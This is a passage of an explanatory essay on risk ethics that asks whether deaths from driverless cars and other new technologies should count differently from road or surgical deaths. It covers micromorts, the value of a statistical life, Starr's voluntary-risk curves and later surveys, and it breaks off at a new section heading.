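# Should deaths from a new technology count differently from deaths from familiar ones?

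## What it means to count some deaths more than others

People tolerate a steady number of deaths from familiar technologies, such as cars and surgery, but often demand that new ones cause far fewer. Philosophers, economists and safety regulators disagree about whether this difference is a mistake or a defensible moral judgement. The answer affects how much governments spend on safety and which machines they allow. This old disagreement now extends to driverless cars and other AI systems.

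A woman drives to work every day and had a general anaesthetic last year. She knows roughly how often each kills people. A company now wants to run driverless cars in her region, and its engineers expect the cars to kill 80 people over a period in which human drivers would have killed 100. She objects. Her neighbour, who also drives, calls this inconsistent and points out that 20 more people will die if she gets her way.

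### Three claims behind one objection

The woman might mean that being killed by a machine is worse than being killed by a human driver. She might mean only that the authorities should spend more to prevent deaths caused by machines. Or she might mean that the company should meet a stricter standard than human drivers do before its cars are allowed on the road. The neighbour's reply that a death is a death answers only the first of these claims.

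A slow, painful death is plainly worse in itself than a quick one. In *Bad Deaths*, Sunstein (1997) counted unusual pain and suffering among the few features that justify special public attention. The others were heavy burdens on third parties and an unfair distribution of victims, which concern a death's wider context more than what the victim goes through.

An industry can spend more to prevent some deaths than others without valuing some people's lives more. In *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff gave the example of the railways. About two thirds of people who die on the railways die by suicide, trespassers form the next largest group, and passengers killed in train accidents probably make up less than 3 percent. Wolff conjectured that the industry nonetheless spends much more to protect passengers, staff and child trespassers than to protect adult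 trespassers. His explanation was that a railway has a greater responsibility to the people it carries and employs, and to children who cannot judge the danger, than to adults who trespass.

One could object that a company's spending shows what it really values. Wolff replied that safety money buys small reductions in many people's risk, not anyone's life. This only partly answers the objection, because Wolff granted that where the yearly toll is steady, as it was when about 3,500 people a year died on British roads, a statistical death comes close to being the real death of an unnamed person. A trespasser's family could still ask why the railway did less for trespassers, and responsibility would have to be a good enough reason.

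A stricter standard is different again, because it governs what is allowed, not how much is spent. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risks, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers. For members of the public, the limit is 1 in 10,000 when someone else imposes the risk on them. HSE can set these limits without believing that a bystander's death is ten times as bad as a worker's. The limits come from *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which is still HSE's published account of how it makes decisions.

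Limits of this kind can also lead to less spending on safety. HSE calls a yearly risk of death below 1 in 1,000,000 "broadly acceptable", with no special measures needed. As Wolff noted, a hazard that reached the whole British population could therefore kill about 50 people a year without anyone having to spend money to reduce it.

A person can also think one kind of death is worse than another without wanting a special policy for it. For example, they might believe that a painful death is worse than a quick one but doubt that officials can measure suffering well enough to include it in their calculations.

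### How to measure a risk of death

A base rate is the measured frequency of deaths from an activity, per person, per mile or per treatment. For American roads, the latest count is in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), which puts the year's deaths at 36,640. The U.S. population in the middle of that year was 341.8 million, according to the Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). Dividing deaths by population gives about 0.000107 deaths per person for the year, or 1 in 9,300.

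Such small fractions are awkward to compare, so risk analysts use the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. The average American faced about 107 micromorts of risk on the road in 2025, or roughly 0.3 a day. That is slightly above HSE's ceiling of 100 micromorts a year for risks imposed on the public, although HSE did not set it for American driving.

NHTSA also estimated a national average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one micromort for every 91 miles. State rates ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. Both the yearly and the mileage figures include deaths of pedestrians and other people outside the vehicles, so neither is exactly a driver's own risk from driving.

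*Risks and side effects*, a leaflet for patients from the Royal College of Anaesthetists, puts the risk of death from the anaesthetic itself at 1 in 100,000. That is 10 micromorts, about the average American's risk of dying on the roads in five weeks. Complications of the surgery kill another 14 in 100,000, or 140 micromorts, which is more than the road risk for a year.

These figures also depend heavily on who the patients are. *Perioperative cardiac arrest deaths in low-risk patients*, a chapter by Cook, Davies and colleagues in a British national audit, explains that the 1-in-100,000 figure describes a healthy adult having routine surgery. The audit's survey recorded one death among 14,201 planned operations and eight among 9,971 urgent or expedited ones. The latter rate is about 800 micromorts per operation. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few deaths, but the gap is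 wide enough to show that no single number describes the risk of an operation.

Expected deaths are the probability of death multiplied by the number of people who face it. If 10,000 people each run a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, the expected number of deaths is one, though the actual number may be none or three. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, noted that professional risk analysts usually mean an expected value when they speak of "risk", while most other people mean something looser. Hansson gave the example of a region where 300 road deaths a year are expected if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Chance largely evens out over so many accidents, so about 100 more people a year will actually die if belts are optional.

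In that example, the 400 deaths that would have happened without the seat-belt law are its counterfactual deaths. For the driverless cars, the counterfactual figure is 100. A technology can therefore kill people and reduce the number of deaths at the same time. The 80 people whom the driverless cars kill need not be among the 100 whom human drivers would have killed. Some of the 80 would otherwise have lived, but usually nobody can tell which ones. Hansson gave a medical example. If a chemical raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 exposed people from 1.0 to 1.5 percent, about 15 of them fall ill. About 10 would have fallen ill anyway, but doctors cannot tell which ones.

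To compare prevented deaths with money, economists use the value of a statistical life. It is what people will pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut:

value of a statistical life = payment ÷ reduction in risk

The current American figure is $14.2 million, from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for changes in prices and incomes. It means a typical person would pay about $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. If 10,000 people each paid that much, they would raise $14.2 million and prevent one expected death. The figure is $14.20 per micromort, so removing a year of road risk would be worth about $1,520 to the average American.

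The name is misleading, as the department admits, because the figure puts a price on small reductions in risk, not on anyone's life. It comes mainly from studies of the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, and their estimates vary widely. Wolff cited a list of estimates ranging from $0.7 million to $16.3 million in 1997 dollars. The formula also assumes that a risk twice as large is worth twice as much to avoid, which is reasonable for small risks but not for large ones. Wolff imagined a game of Russian roulette in which the gun has two million chambers and one bullet. Someone might play once for a pound. The same person should, by the formula, accept a million pounds to play with only two chambers, but it would be odd to call them irrational for refusing.

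### Equal and unequal weighting

Equal weighting is the view that a death counts the same in a public decision whatever technology caused it. It is official policy in U.S. transport, where the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* set a single national value for preventing a death, regardless of "the mode of travel, or the nature of the risk". The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* is more flexible. It calls for greater consistency between decisions, but also supports research into which values suit different contexts.

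The best short argument for equal weighting is that unequal weighting can let more people die. Suppose a government has $142 million to spend on safety. It can prevent ordinary road deaths at $14.2 million each, or deaths caused by driverless cars at $28.4 million each. The money would save ten people if spent on ordinary roads but only five if spent on driverless cars. The five more people who die if the government chooses driverless cars have as much to lose as anyone else, and it would be hard to explain to them why the cause of death mattered more than the number of deaths. If everyone is equally exposed to both hazards, equal weighting also gives each person a better chance of survival.

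Unequal weighting is the view that some deaths deserve more prevention, or a stricter standard, because of how they come about. Its defenders argue that a tally of deaths leaves out what people do to one another. Risks do not simply exist, Hansson wrote; "they are taken, run, or imposed". Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will stop the leak but has a 90 percent chance of dying, or vent the gas, which exposes 10,000 people nearby to a 1-in-1,000 risk of death each. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and venting means 10. Even so, Hansson argued, a rational manager may refuse to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

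Nine extra expected deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness, and a reader may well think it too many. But anyone who feels some reluctance to send the repairman in already accepts that the number of deaths is not the only thing that counts. That reluctance doesn't depend on thinking the repairman's death worse than a neighbour's.

That does not justify every unequal standard. Anyone defending one has to identify a feature of how the deaths happen and show that it matters, and it is not obvious that newness alone does. People will pay more to avoid deaths that they dread or feel they cannot control, but Sunstein argued that some of these judgements rest on selective attention and confusion. Few causes of death are wholly beyond control, so it is more useful to ask what controlling them would cost.

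Equal weighting still allows strict tests for new machines. Someone who counts every death the same may want a long trial of driverless cars because nobody yet knows how many people they will kill. The two views conflict when a stricter standard is expected to cause more deaths than it prevents.

### Disagreeing about values, facts or both

The woman might agree with her neighbour that the driverless cars will kill 80 people where human drivers would have killed 100, and still object. Their disagreement would then be about values, and crash records couldn't settle it.

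They might instead agree that all deaths count equally and disagree about the engineers' estimate of 80 deaths. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the estimate is right and a 40 percent chance that the true number is 150. Her expected toll is then 108 deaths, which is worse than human driving, so she can oppose the cars while counting all deaths equally, as her neighbour does. Hansson defended this sort of doubt, arguing that for someone outside a field, the possibility that the experts are mistaken may be the largest part of the risk, and that rationality does not require anyone to treat experts as infallible.

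In practice the two kinds of disagreement occur together. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, analysed a national survey of 5,255 American adults and sorted them into four groups by their views on the risks of AI. The most worried group, which they labelled "Extreme Alarm", made up 29 percent. The groups more worried about AI also tended to see local road dangers, such as speeding and drunk driving, as more serious.

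The exception was the question of how AI compares with human drivers, where people's answers followed their trust rather than their general worry about AI. Most people have no crash data of their own, so they must decide whose numbers to believe, even though the question sounds factual. The survey suggests that the woman and her neighbour could read the same safety record and come away with different numbers, but it cannot show how much people would change their minds if they had better data. When the neighbour calls her inconsistent for accepting ordinary cars but not driverless ones, he assumes that she shares both his numbers and his way of weighing them.

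## If you accept cars, must you accept this?

The neighbour's charge of inconsistency is one case of an argument that people also use to defend chemicals and power stations. Written out, it goes:

1. You accept the risk of driving.
2. The risk from this new technology is smaller than the risk of driving.
3. So you should accept the new technology.

Hansson (2004) called this the "sheer size fallacy" and put it first in *Fallacies of Risk*, a short essay on ten mistakes common in public debates. One example is the claim that people must accept exposure to a chemical because it is less likely to kill them than lightning is. But people can't choose between the two risks, because they face lightning whether or not they accept the chemical. Hansson argued that deciding about a pesticide requires comparing it with its alternatives, such as another pesticide or a method that needs none.

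The conclusion also depends on an unstated third premise, that anyone who accepts one risk should accept every smaller one. Few people would agree with that if it were stated. A patient who accepts a 10-in-a-million chance of death from a general anaesthetic has no reason to let a stranger expose him to another five-in-a-million chance with no benefit to him.

The word "accept" can also mislead. As Hansson pointed out, circumstances force some large risks on us, and we choose others mainly for their benefits. Nobody chooses the risk of being struck by lightning, and someone who has to drive to work has not chosen the dangers of the road in any strong sense. People may also put up with a risk while trying to reduce it. NHTSA estimated that American road deaths fell by about 6.7 percent in 2025, from 39,254 the year before. It would be odd to treat the earlier figure as a number of deaths that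 Americans had approved, and odder to let the makers of other products cause as many.

### Choosing between options

People accept options, not risks, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his co-authors argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981). Risk is only one feature of an option, along with its benefits, costs and alternatives. Fischhoff's *Acceptable Risk: A Conceptual Proposal* (1994) gives the example of a driver who may take an extra risk to pass a slow car but put off a trip home until well after the bars close, because waiting is little trouble. The driver has no fixed level of acceptable risk, even on one road, and Fischhoff suggested that the phrase "acceptable level of risk" might best be avoided.

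Suppose a woman faces the average American's road risk of 107 micromorts a year and is considering a new furniture spray that would add one more. She can price both risks at the Department of Transportation's $14.20 per micromort. The benefits below are made-up figures for what each option is worth to her in a year, after subtracting what she pays for it.

| Option | Benefit | Risk in micromorts | Cost of the risk | What is left |
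|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling by road | $6,000 | 107 | $1,519 | $4,481 |
| The spray, if she has little use for it | $5 | 1 | $14.20 | −$9.20 |
| The spray, if she finds it useful | $40 | 1 | $14.20 | $25.80 |
| A safer spray that works as well | $40 | 0.1 | $1.42 | $38.58 |

She should refuse the spray if she has little use for it. She should also refuse it if she finds it useful but can buy the safer one, even though it would be worth having if it were the only spray on sale. In both cases she is consistent in turning down one micromort while living with 107. She puts the same value on avoiding each micromort, so she can refuse the spray and still count a death from it the same as a death on the road.

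Hansson would have disliked the table, because the list of ten also includes the "fallacy of pricing". Hansson argues that what we will pay to save a life depends on the circumstances, so a general-purpose price hides a moral dilemma. But the example doesn't need prices. A person who has never put a figure on her life can see that a useless product is not worth any risk, and that a product with the same benefit and a tenth of the risk is better.

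The comparison fails equally in the other direction. A critic of cars might tell the woman that because she refused one micromort from a spray, she must also refuse 107 from driving. Hansson called this the "converse sheer size fallacy".

If people choose options, a regulator cannot look up the risk that the public already tolerates and apply it to everything else, as the engineer Chauncey Starr had hoped to do. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency surveyed the standards that various agencies used and found no fixed level of risk acceptable in all cases. Fischhoff thought the agencies were right to vary their standards, because making the same demands of very different technologies would have ignored each one's benefits. He proposed instead that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Taken literally, that gives a veto to any person for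 whom the risks outweigh the benefits, and Fischhoff allowed for compromises to make it workable.

### How small risks add up

Another problem with the consistency argument appears only when people use it more than once. Suppose a hundred companies each sell a product that adds one micromort a year to everyone's risk. Each company correctly points out that its product is less than a hundredth as dangerous as the roads. A person who accepts every product for that reason takes on about 100 extra micromorts a year, nearly as much risk as the roads pose. In the United States, each product would kill about 342 people a year, and all hundred together would kill about 34,000.

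Under the consistency argument, we compare each new risk with a benchmark such as driving but never add the new risks together, so the argument gives no point at which to stop accepting them. The hundred-and-first product is as small a risk compared with driving as the first was. Yet expected deaths can be added. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson (2005) gives the example of a 1 percent chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2 percent chance of one that kills one person, which together come to 0.07 expected deaths.

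Regulators can make the same mistake. A hundred separate hazards could each expose a person to just under one micromort a year, which HSE considers "broadly acceptable", and together expose them to almost 100, HSE's ceiling for imposed risks.

*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2020) argues that any rule for ignoring risks below some threshold either requires people to ignore things they plainly should not, such as a person's certain death, or cannot be used by ordinary people with limited information. Suppose a man is certain to die this year from exactly one of two million equally likely causes. Each cause has a half-micromort chance of killing him, so a rule that drops every risk below one micromort drops them all. To avoid this, the rule would have to apply to the total, and someone would have to find and add up two million risks before deciding which to ignore.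 This is a serious objection to a threshold as a principle, but it is less serious for an office that cannot investigate everything and uses a threshold to decide where to look first, provided that someone occasionally checks the total.

People exposed to a hundred small risks may still reasonably accept them all, 100 micromorts in total, if each product is worth more to them than the micromort it adds and none has a safer substitute. But they need to know what each product does for them, and comparing its risk with that of driving doesn't show this.

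### What survives of the argument

The neighbour has a much better case than the person who compares a chemical with lightning. Driverless cars and human drivers are direct alternatives, since each trip uses one or the other. Both get people to work, and both endanger roughly the same drivers, passengers and pedestrians. If 80 people will die under one arrangement and 100 under the other, the neighbour needs only the modest principle that anyone who treats two risks differently must give a reason when the benefits, the alternatives and the people exposed are the same. He does not have to claim that accepting a risk commits anyone to accepting every smaller one.

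This version is hard to reject, because denying it means saying that two options can be alike in every way that matters and still deserve different treatment. The woman could still be right, but newness alone isn't enough to justify her view. She has to find some further difference, perhaps in who agreed to the risk or in how far anyone can trust the figure of 80.

Most comparisons in public debate do not meet these strict conditions. A company that sells a medical chatbot cannot defend its errors by pointing to road deaths, because nobody uses a chatbot instead of a car. It would have to compare the chatbot with what its users would otherwise have had, whether that was a doctor, a telephone advice line or no advice at all.

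Exposure is easy to misjudge even when two options do the same job. Wolff repeated an example from John Adams, a writer on risk. Traffic kills fewer child pedestrians in Britain now than it has for decades, which Adams attributed to parents keeping their children away from roads they think are dangerous, not to safer roads. A new machine might likewise have a low death toll because people stay out of its way, and a fair comparison would have to count what they lose by doing so.

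The modest principle doesn't require exact equality, which is unrealistic in practice. If driverless cars killed 99 people where human drivers killed 100, a slight difference in comfort or convenience might be enough reason to prefer either, but if they killed 10, keeping them off the road would require a much stronger reason.

Some of the reasons people offer are on Hansson's list of ten fallacies. The woman might say that the cars should be delayed because we will know more about them later. That is true at every stage of every decision, so by itself it would justify waiting forever, and people may die in the meantime. Hansson considered this "delay fallacy" one of the most dangerous on the list, since people can nearly always use it to block something that would reduce risk. The company might say that nobody has proved its cars dangerous. Scientists demand strong proof before they accept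 a new effect because they especially want to avoid false alarms. When lives are at stake, missing a real danger is often the worse mistake, so it can be right to act on weaker evidence. The company's engineers also cannot claim the decision because measuring the danger is their job, since knowing how large a risk is does not qualify anyone to say whether other people should bear it.

### The argument from lives lost

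The consistency argument is about what one person accepts. A better argument for equal weighting starts from a public budget that could save either ten people or five. Wolff named this the "irrationality argument" in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* and set it out with British figures from the early 2000s.

Britain then valued the prevention of a death at a little over £1 million. Wolff illustrated this figure with the example of a factory that has 1,000 operators and a type of machine that kills 1 in 10,000 of its operators each year. The factory can expect one death every ten years. A modification that halves the danger would save half a life over that time, so the owner should make it if it costs less than £500,000.

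The railways, by contrast, had spent about £585 million on technology to make a train that passes a red signal less likely to hit another train. Wolff put the cost at between £5 million and £20 million for each life saved, depending on the period and on whether injuries are counted as fractions of a death. A more thorough system, Automatic Train Protection, would have cost at least £3.6 billion, and even its defenders admitted that this came to nearly £100 million per passenger life saved. About six passengers a year were dying in train accidents, compared with about 3,500 people a year on the roads, around 2,000 of them in cars.

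At those prices, the £585 million saved between 29 and 117 people, and the £3.6 billion would have saved about 36. If road schemes could save lives at £1 million each, the same sums would have saved 585 and 3,600. The second figure is unrealistic because it exceeds a year's road deaths, and the cheap improvements would run out long before then. Wolff estimated more cautiously that the money already spent on the railways could perhaps have saved ten times as many people on the roads. Even if the true ratio were three, many people would have died because of a priority that few of them knew about.

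Safety measures can also kill people directly. After a rail shattered under a high-speed train at Hatfield, north of London, and four people died, the industry imposed speed limits across the network while it checked the track for similar faults. The timetable collapsed and passengers switched to driving. One estimate puts the extra road deaths at as many as five in the first month, more than the crash had killed, but it has no clear source, so it is weak evidence. Sunstein had cited the case as an example of people overreacting to a small risk. Wolff thought the passengers had behaved quite sensibly, given that the trains were no longer reliable; any excessive caution was the industry's.

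The same reasoning now appears in arguments about driverless cars. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, quotes a surgeon who sees "a public health imperative" to expand the use of these cars quickly. The surgeon cites more than 39,000 American road deaths in a year and 10,000 crash victims arriving in emergency rooms every day. Those figures show how much harm there is to prevent, but not how much of it driverless cars would prevent. The post also presents a book whose authors argue the opposite.

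Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, objected to holding every sector to one standard. Traffic safety is tied to town planning, workplace safety to labour law, and breast screening to how a country organises preventive medicine. A single calculation that moved money between sectors to minimise total deaths would ignore these ties, and Hansson thought it incompatible with democratic decision-making.

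The British example partly supports this. Most people who defended Automatic Train Protection did so less for safety than because they expected it to make the railway run better. Dividing its whole cost by the number of lives saved repeats the consistency argument's mistake of ignoring that people accept options rather than risks. But Hansson's objection is a reason to count a scheme's other benefits, not to count a passenger's death for more than a motorist's. A government can consider town planning and labour law while valuing every death equally.

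### What safety spending is for

Wolff granted that the railway spending was an inefficient way to save lives, but whether it was irrational depends on its purpose. If safety policy has any aim besides reducing the actual chance of death, the lives-lost calculation is incomplete and has to be redone. Of the other possible aims, Wolff examined reducing fear most closely, though he also discussed the cause of an accident and the blame and shame that follow it.

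People want more from public policy than the fewest possible deaths. Wolff observed that a speed limit of 10 miles an hour would nearly eliminate fatal road accidents, and no one seriously proposes it. A society that accepts some deaths for the sake of shorter journeys can hardly object in principle to accepting some for the sake of peace of mind.

Defenders of the irrationality argument have a good reply, that safety policy *ought* to aim at objective risk. They can agree that fear is terrible to live with, and even that it does more harm than the small risks that provoke it. Their remedy is to tell people the truth, so that they fear what is likely to hurt them. In Britain, this could have corrected a large error. When researchers asked about 1,000 people how many passengers died in railway accidents each year, the average answer, excluding extreme ones, was 99, while the true figure was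 about six.

Wolff doubted that information campaigns would change what people fear. They are expensive and rarely do more than a little good, and the public distrusts most of those who might run them. He suggested that the cheapest way to calm people might be to spend huge sums on almost useless safety devices. He mentioned the life-jackets on commercial aircraft and wondered whether they had saved anyone recently. He was not proud of humanity for this, and he did not claim that current practice was right.

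The devices may reduce fear, but Wolff gave no figures for how much, and the survey gives some grounds for doubt. People who believe that 99 passengers die each year, when six do, are unlikely to notice if the number falls to three. Any comfort would have to come from seeing the money spent. Automatic Train Protection would have cost £60 per person, spread over about 60 million people. The 36 lives it would have saved, valued at £1 million each, justify 60p of that. Better-running trains might justify part of the remaining £59.40, and relief from fear would have to justify the rest. Researchers could test whether it does by telling people how safe they already are on trains, then asking what they would pay to feel safer.

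Even if reassurance is worth a great deal, the people who die because money was spent on it are mostly road users, and they are not the ones being reassured. A father whose daughter died at a junction that the council could not afford to improve might accept that the money had gone to save more lives elsewhere, but he would find it much harder to accept that it had gone to calm railway passengers who were already safer than she was.

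## Risks people choose and risks they do not

Drivers choose to drive, but nobody asks the people who live beside a chemical plant whether they want one there. If that difference matters enough, someone can consistently accept the death rate from cars and reject a much lower one from a new machine. In a 1969 paper in *Science*, Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than the involuntary risks they accept.

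### Starr's thousandfold gap

Starr assumed that societies find an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its deaths by trial and error, and that accident records therefore show the balance people have accepted. He also assumed that these preferences last long enough to predict what people will accept in future.

He measured risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure. For example, if the average American spends an hour a day on the road, the daily risk of about 0.3 micromorts is also the hourly risk. With an hourly rate, he could compare skiing, which most skiers do for a few days a year, with electricity, which people use all the time.

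He measured benefit in dollars per person per year. For an activity that people choose, he used what the average participant spent on it. For one that they do not choose, he estimated how much it added to the average person's income. For electric power, for example, he estimated how much smaller the American economy would be without it. He assumed that 35 percent of the country's energy went into making electricity and that output depended on energy use. This gave a benefit of about $1,000 per person, almost a quarter of national output per head.

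Starr called an activity voluntary if people decide by their own values whether to take part, and involuntary if a controlling body, such as a government agency, sets the terms. He classed hunting, skiing and smoking as voluntary. His involuntary group had four members: electric power, commercial aviation, natural hazards and motor vehicles. He included motor vehicles because they had begun as a sport and become a necessity.

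He then plotted risk against benefit and drew one curve for each group. At the same level of benefit, the voluntary curve was about a thousand times higher. Both curves rose steeply, roughly as the cube of the benefit:

accepted risk ∝ benefit³

Under this rule, people will accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr found a similar pattern in mining, where accident rates rose with roughly the cube of the hourly wage. He also noticed that as cars and airliners became safer, more people used them, until the risk levelled off near the death rate from disease. He suggested that people might judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease.

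### What happened when others redid the sums

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's analysis with the same data. They worried that people were citing his results as if they were laws of human behaviour.

Otway and Cohen began with the miners. Only part of a miner's wage is payment for danger, because people in safe jobs also earn wages. In 1967 the basic work of a coal miner was worth about $2.00 an hour. When Otway and Cohen subtracted that amount, the relationship between risk and pay was no longer cubic but close to a straight line. Larger mines also tended to pay more than smaller ones despite having fewer accidents, so something other than danger was affecting wages.

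They then used a computer to fit curves to Starr's two groups of activities. They left out natural hazards, which have no benefit and which Starr had placed arbitrarily on the chart.

| | Starr's reading | Otway and Cohen's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary activities | risk ∝ benefit³ | risk ∝ benefit^1.8 |
| Involuntary activities | risk ∝ benefit³ | risk ∝ benefit⁶, roughly |
| Gap between the curves | about 1,000 throughout | varies with benefit, and the curves cross |

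If the curves for voluntary and involuntary risk have the same exponent, the ratio between them is the same at every level of benefit. With exponents of 1.8 for voluntary risk and 6 for involuntary risk, the ratio shrinks by a factor of about 18 each time the benefit doubles. Suppose people tolerate a thousand times more voluntary than involuntary risk for activities worth $200 a year. They would then tolerate about 54 times more at $400 and 3 times more at $800. The two levels would be equal a little above $1,000, and beyond that people would tolerate more involuntary risk than voluntary risk. Otway and Cohen concluded that any numerical relationship between the two was speculative.

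Their exponents are not a reliable replacement for Starr's, because the involuntary curve rests on only three points. They admitted that so few points did not really justify fitting curves, and that they had done it only to test Starr's cubic relationships impartially.

The position of electric power on Starr's graph is also in doubt. Starr put the benefit of electricity at $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen noted that the whole output of the American electricity, gas and sanitary industries came to only about $100 per person. Neither figure is clearly right. Under Starr's cube rule, a tenth of the benefit corresponds to a thousandth of the acceptable risk, so using $100 would move electric power from the involuntary curve to the voluntary one, a shift as large as the gap Starr was trying to measure.

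The comparison with disease is no stronger. While car travel grew about sevenfold, Americans' real disposable income grew about fourfold, so people may have driven more because they could afford to. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk matter a good deal to people, but they doubted that accident records could show how much.

### Why a tolerated risk may not be a justified one

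Even perfect curves would show only what risks people have tolerated. The biologist Joshua Lederberg complained in a newspaper column that Starr had counted the deaths linked to conventional electricity, four a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and used them as a criterion for judging nuclear power. Starr, then dean of engineering at UCLA, replied in a letter (1970) that he had made "no attempt to establish or advocate social value criteria". He said he had wanted to describe the historical balance between benefit and risk, and he called the analysis approximate and exploratory.

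That is a fair defence of the paper, but it does not justify using the paper's numbers to set limits. A death rate can persist because people do not know about it, because those who bear it have no say, or because nobody has found a cheap way to reduce it. If a mine is the only employer in a town, its accident rate shows what the miners had to accept to feed their families. An owner who cites that rate as the level of danger miners find acceptable is using their lack of other work as a reason not to make the mine safer.

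Past practice is still some evidence of which risks people accept. If voters have debated a speed limit for decades and kept it, they have more plausibly accepted the consequences than miners who never had a choice. But accident records cannot distinguish the two cases, because they show how many people died but not what people believed or what else they could have done.

### Asking people directly

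An alternative is to ask people what they would accept. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein observed that people respond to the hazards they perceive, so mistaken perceptions can misdirect protective efforts. The three psychologists and two colleagues had published a survey on the subject in 1978. Its 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their husbands.

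The survey covered 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated how likely each was to kill people, and others rated its benefit to society. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 20 meant twice as risky or beneficial. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and in the last two cases by how many times. Finally, they rated each item on nine seven-point scales, including how voluntary, new and controllable the risk was and how much people dreaded it.

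Participants judged the risk to be too high half the time and acceptable only 40 percent of the time. This is direct evidence, at least for these participants, against inferring approval of a risk from accident records. The researchers then adjusted each risk to the level that participants said they would accept. Acceptable risk rose with benefit, as Starr had thought, but the correlations in the two groups were only 0.42 and 0.31.

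Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey with 75 Americans recruited online in August 2013. People still ranked the 30 items in much the same order for both risk and benefit (the correlations between the two surveys were 0.83 and 0.91). Perceived risk was unrelated to perceived benefit in both surveys.

The judgements of what was acceptable changed much more. In 2013, people called 66 percent of the risks acceptable and 26 percent too high. Many of the activities had become safer since 1978, which may explain the change. The League's members were also liberal and environmentally minded, so they may have had stricter standards. The link between acceptable risk and benefit disappeared, with correlations slightly below zero.

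The answers about particular activities look unreliable. On average, people wanted motor vehicles to be 5 to 8 times safer and skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer, but wanted smoking to stay almost as risky as it was, a combination that few people would be likely to defend.

### Choice and dread

In 1978, how risky an activity seemed was almost uncorrelated with how voluntary it was (0.08), while its correlation with dread was 0.64. The 2013 ratings suggest why a simple link between voluntariness and perceived risk might be hard to find. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were among the items that seemed most dangerous, but people rated smoking as one of the most voluntary of the 30 items and nuclear power as the least voluntary.

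Involuntary risks also tend to have other features that people dislike. Both surveys used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. One group consisted mainly of ratings for how new and poorly understood a risk was, and the other of ratings for how dreadful or deadly it was. In 1978 voluntariness had a loading, which measures how closely a rating follows a group, of 0.89 on the first group and 0.03 on the second. By 2013 the loadings were 0.64 and 0.65, so involuntary risks tended to be both less understood and more dreaded.

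To separate these effects, Fox-Glassman and Weber used all nine ratings together to predict how risky each activity seemed. With the other ratings held fixed, each step towards "involuntary" on the seven-point scale added about 10 points to perceived risk, where handguns scored highest at 77. Each step towards "dread" added about 3 points, which could easily have been chance. This suggests that people see involuntary risks as greater even after allowing for dread.

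That result calls for caution because the calculation covers only 30 activities and the nine ratings overlap. Involuntary risks, for instance, were nearly always ones that people thought they could not control. When ratings overlap this much, a method that estimates the separate effect of each can give odd answers. The calculation also implied that more controllable activities seem *riskier*, by almost 15 points per step, although lack of control was one of the main components of the dread group.

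A risk can also seem large without seeming unacceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber used the dread and unknown groups of ratings to predict the level of risk people would accept, but the two groups explained only about a fifth of the variation. People accepted less risk from activities that scored higher on the unknown ratings, while dread had no clear effect. This gives some support to the idea that people want stricter limits for what is new and poorly understood. Because Fox-Glassman and Weber did not test voluntariness separately, it is unclear how much of that is due to lack of choice.

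None of this gives a number to replace Starr's factor of a thousand. Regulators who treat the two kinds of risk differently use much smaller factors. HSE's ceiling for workers, for example, is ten times its ceiling for the public. A factor of a thousand would lower the public's ceiling to one micromort a year, the top of HSE's "broadly acceptable" range.

### What it costs to avoid a risk

Starr had to class every activity as either voluntary or involuntary, but few risks are wholly involuntary. In "Bad Deaths", Sunstein asked how much people would have to give up to gain control over a risk, and the same question applies to choice. A family living beside a chemical plant could move. If moving means a week's inconvenience, their risk is close to voluntary, but if it means losing their home and both parents' jobs, it is not. People in the 2013 survey seem to have thought in similar terms,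 rating even nuclear power only 5.08 out of 7 for involuntariness.

Choosing a risk also requires knowing about it. A family that has never heard of the plant's emissions has not chosen to breathe them, even if moving would be cheap. A risk is therefore voluntary if a person takes it knowingly and could reasonably avoid it.

Sunstein lists three features that deserve special attention (suffering, burdens on third parties and unfair distribution). Involuntariness is not among them, but unfair distribution could cover much of what troubles people about it. For example, if only the richer neighbours of a plant can afford to move, the deaths will be mostly among the poor.

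But how hard a risk is to avoid cannot be all that matters. Suppose a man practises archery across a public footpath and posts his hours on the gate. Walkers know about the danger and can avoid it with a five-minute detour, so anyone who walks through has taken a voluntary risk. Most people would still say the archer should stop. Sunstein's approach can often support that conclusion, because moving one target may be less trouble than sending hundreds of walkers round. If only one person uses the path each week, though, the detour may be less trouble than moving the target, and it still seems wrong to make her take it. The archer is imposing a risk on her without her agreement, however easily she can avoid it. The risk of an earthquake, by contrast, may be very hard to avoid, but nobody imposes it.

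### Six people at risk

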